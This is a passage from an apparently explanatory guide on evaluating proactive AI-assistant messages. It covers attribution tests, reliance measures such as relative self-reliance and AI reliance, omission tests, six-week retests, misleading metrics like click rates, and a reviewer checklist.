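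One planted error per person is usually enough. A test with many errors would measure how people treat an assistant they have already learned to distrust. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, $0.24 after three, and $0.21 after five.

If each participant tries more than one design, the order has to vary. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a voice agent that either spoke up in a group conversation or first raised a virtual hand. Ratings for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70 with the raised hand, but every group tried that version second. As the paper acknowledges, the ratings may have risen because people were getting used to the agent.

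Researchers should record more than the final decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recommend measuring separately whether people doubt a claim, whether they try to check it, whether the check succeeds and whether they rely on the claim anyway. In the bill test, a participant might open the bill but overlook the words "installation fee", in which case making the bill clearer would help more than changing the label.

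### Scoring reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the balance between the two. A common but crude measure is how often people agree with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, because agreement doesn't clearly indicate reliance when the person already held the same opinion.

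Two ratios, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) sets out, do this by comparing people's decisions before and after the advice:

- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of people who keep a correct opinion when the AI contradicts it. If 80 participants correctly think that their bill hasn't gone up, and 52 of them still think so after a false warning, the ratio is 65%.
- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of people who give up a wrong opinion when the AI corrects it. If 50 participants overlook a real increase, and 40 of them accept the assistant's warning, the ratio is 80%.

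It is best to report both, because an assistant that people always obey would score 100% on the second and zero on the first.

These ratios are hard to apply to proactive messages because the user often has no opinion about the bill until the message arrives. If the researchers ask for one first, they add the kind of obstacle that made people more careful in the experiment on healthier meals. Where nobody recorded a first opinion, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead compares people who got advice with a group who got none. Suppose that 10% of people with no message change provider, and 37% of those with the false warning do. The warning raised the share who change by 27 percentage points out of a possible 90, so its acceptance rate is 30%.

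Signal detection also works for advice if accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The next table continues the invented example. Any of the three marked outcomes could occur alongside the drop from 38% to 12%.

| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Marked, little change | 70% | 28% | 1.11 |
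| Marked, users accept less of everything | 50% | 15% | 1.04 |
| Marked, users judge better | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |

Only the last outcome is an improvement in reliance. In the one before it, half as many people act on wrong advice, which would look excellent in a test that contained only errors. Similar results may be common in practice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved problems with a warning, with highlighting of uncertain words, or with advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but the methods generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

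The reliance test also needs more people than the attribution test. A company would need about 290 users per design, all of whom received wrong advice, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who accept it.

Some proactive messages suggest wording or a plan, and people may use only part of it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely 47 participants' writing resembled an AI suggestion. As a baseline, they also compared the suggestion with answers from people who hadn't seen it, since two texts on the same subject will overlap anyway. A company could use this method to test an assistant that suggests email replies, though resemblance alone doesn't show that the user was wrong to borrow.

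### Problems the assistant doesn't report

To catch omission errors, the researchers also have to plant a problem that the assistant doesn't mention. They might let it report four price increases correctly over several weeks, then add a fifth to the simulated account with no message. They would then measure how many participants find the fifth increase within a set time.

This test needs a third group who get no proactive messages, because comparing only the marked and unmarked designs can't show whether the messages themselves stop people from looking. If 40% of both the marked and unmarked groups miss the increase, the mark has made no difference. But if only 10% of the third group miss it, the messages have stopped people from looking.

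The company should also test a version in which the assistant names the accounts it can't see. If participants then check those accounts themselves, naming them may help more than any change to the label.

Researchers should not put planted errors or hidden problems in real customers' accounts. The audit can use real messages with proper privacy protection, but the reliance test should use simulated money. Researchers should explain the planted errors to participants at the end.

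### Testing again after some weeks

People may read a new label carefully in the first week and stop noticing it by the sixth, as they lose interest in repeated security warnings. Short trials can't detect this. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), which studied 12 graduate students using a proactive assistant in Slack, lists its short duration as a limitation because engagement often drops once the novelty wears off. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time.

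The fourth part repeats the attribution and reliance tests after about six weeks of normal use. Participants in the first round will have learned that a message's origin matters, so some users should take only the second round. Another group should see the mark for the first time in week six. If these newcomers do well and the long-term users do badly, the mark has probably become less effective with repeated exposure. If both groups do badly, something else may have changed, such as the messages.

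The two rounds need different messages, and half the participants should get the sets in reverse order. *Re-examining the bad news game* illustrates why. The researchers swapped the headlines used before and after the game for some players, and found no significant change overall. Players who saw the headlines in an earlier study's order seemed to become more suspicious, but this may have been due to the choice of headlines.

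### Measures that mislead

Click rates, which every company already has, are a poor test of whether users can tell unasked messages from replies. A user may tap a message because it is useful, because they want to check a doubtful claim or because they think it answers their question. A better mark could lead more users to tap to check a claim and fewer to tap because they mistake the message for a reply, leaving the total unchanged. Companies that try to maximise clicks may also make messages harder to recognise. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends varying the wording, with a reminder one time and a "curiosity hook" the next, because people learn to dismiss identical notifications before reading them.

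User satisfaction is also a poor test of whether people can tell unprompted messages from replies. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

Asking users "Did you see the label?" reveals that there was a label, and some people will say yes to be agreeable. Others will say no because they have forgotten reading it. A company that asks anyway should also ask users who had no label, since their yes answers show how many people are guessing. Users who did see the label may still not have understood it.

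Ibrahim and colleagues propose more informative measures, including whether people check the assistant's claims and how closely their reliance on it matches its accuracy. To measure the second, researchers must know which claims were wrong, which is easiest when they planted the errors themselves.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

The causes in this table are the first ones to investigate, not certain diagnoses.

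| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive messages open with "Sure" | The model received a hidden trigger message as a user's turn | Tell the model the true source, and check the opening before display |
| Some real replies have a "Not a reply" label | The app treats missing records as proof that nobody asked | Show "Origin not recorded" and fix the record |
| Users recognise messages in the app but not on the lock screen | The mark is outside the text | Put the origin in the opening sentence |
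| Users deny asking for alerts they set up | They have forgotten the standing request | Give its date and a link to delete it |
| Hits and false alarms both rise | The label works as a general warning | Name the trigger, and keep the label off replies |
| Users know the origin but still accept wrong advice | Checking takes too much effort | Put the bill or other source one tap away |
| Users miss more unreported problems | They take silence as good news | List what the assistant checked and what it couldn't see |
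| The mark works in week one but not in week six | There are too many messages | Send fewer, and group the minor ones |
| User "requests" rise after the assistant starts proposing actions | The log counts approvals as requests | Record the proposal and the approval separately |

### A checklist for reviewers without the code

A reviewer with an ordinary account can do most of these checks within a week. An assistant that fails any of the first three should not pass, no matter how good the company's own figures are.

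1. **Crossed messages.** Schedule a report, and ask an unrelated question a few seconds before it is due. A colleague who doesn't know about the schedule can tell which message is the answer.
2. **The next day.** Scroll back to the report. Its origin is still visible.
3. **Outside the thread.** Read the report as a phone notification, as copied text and with a screen reader. The origin is clear each time.
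4. **An honest explanation.** Ask "Did I ask for this?" about the scheduled report and about a message the assistant chose to send. Both answers match the settings.
5. **Defaults.** Open a new account and list the proactive features that are already on. The app doesn't describe their messages as something the user requested.
6. **Stopping.** Delete the scheduled report. No more reports arrive, and the old ones still show which instruction caused them.
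7. **Approvals.** Approve an action the assistant proposed. The activity log names the assistant as the one who proposed it.
8. **Additions.** Ask ten simple questions on subjects that advertisers care about. Any paid material is outside the answer and names the company that paid.
9. **Evidence.** Ask the company for its attribution results on both proactive messages and replies, its acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, the share of unreported problems that users missed, and the dates of both rounds. Click rates and satisfaction scores are not a substitute.
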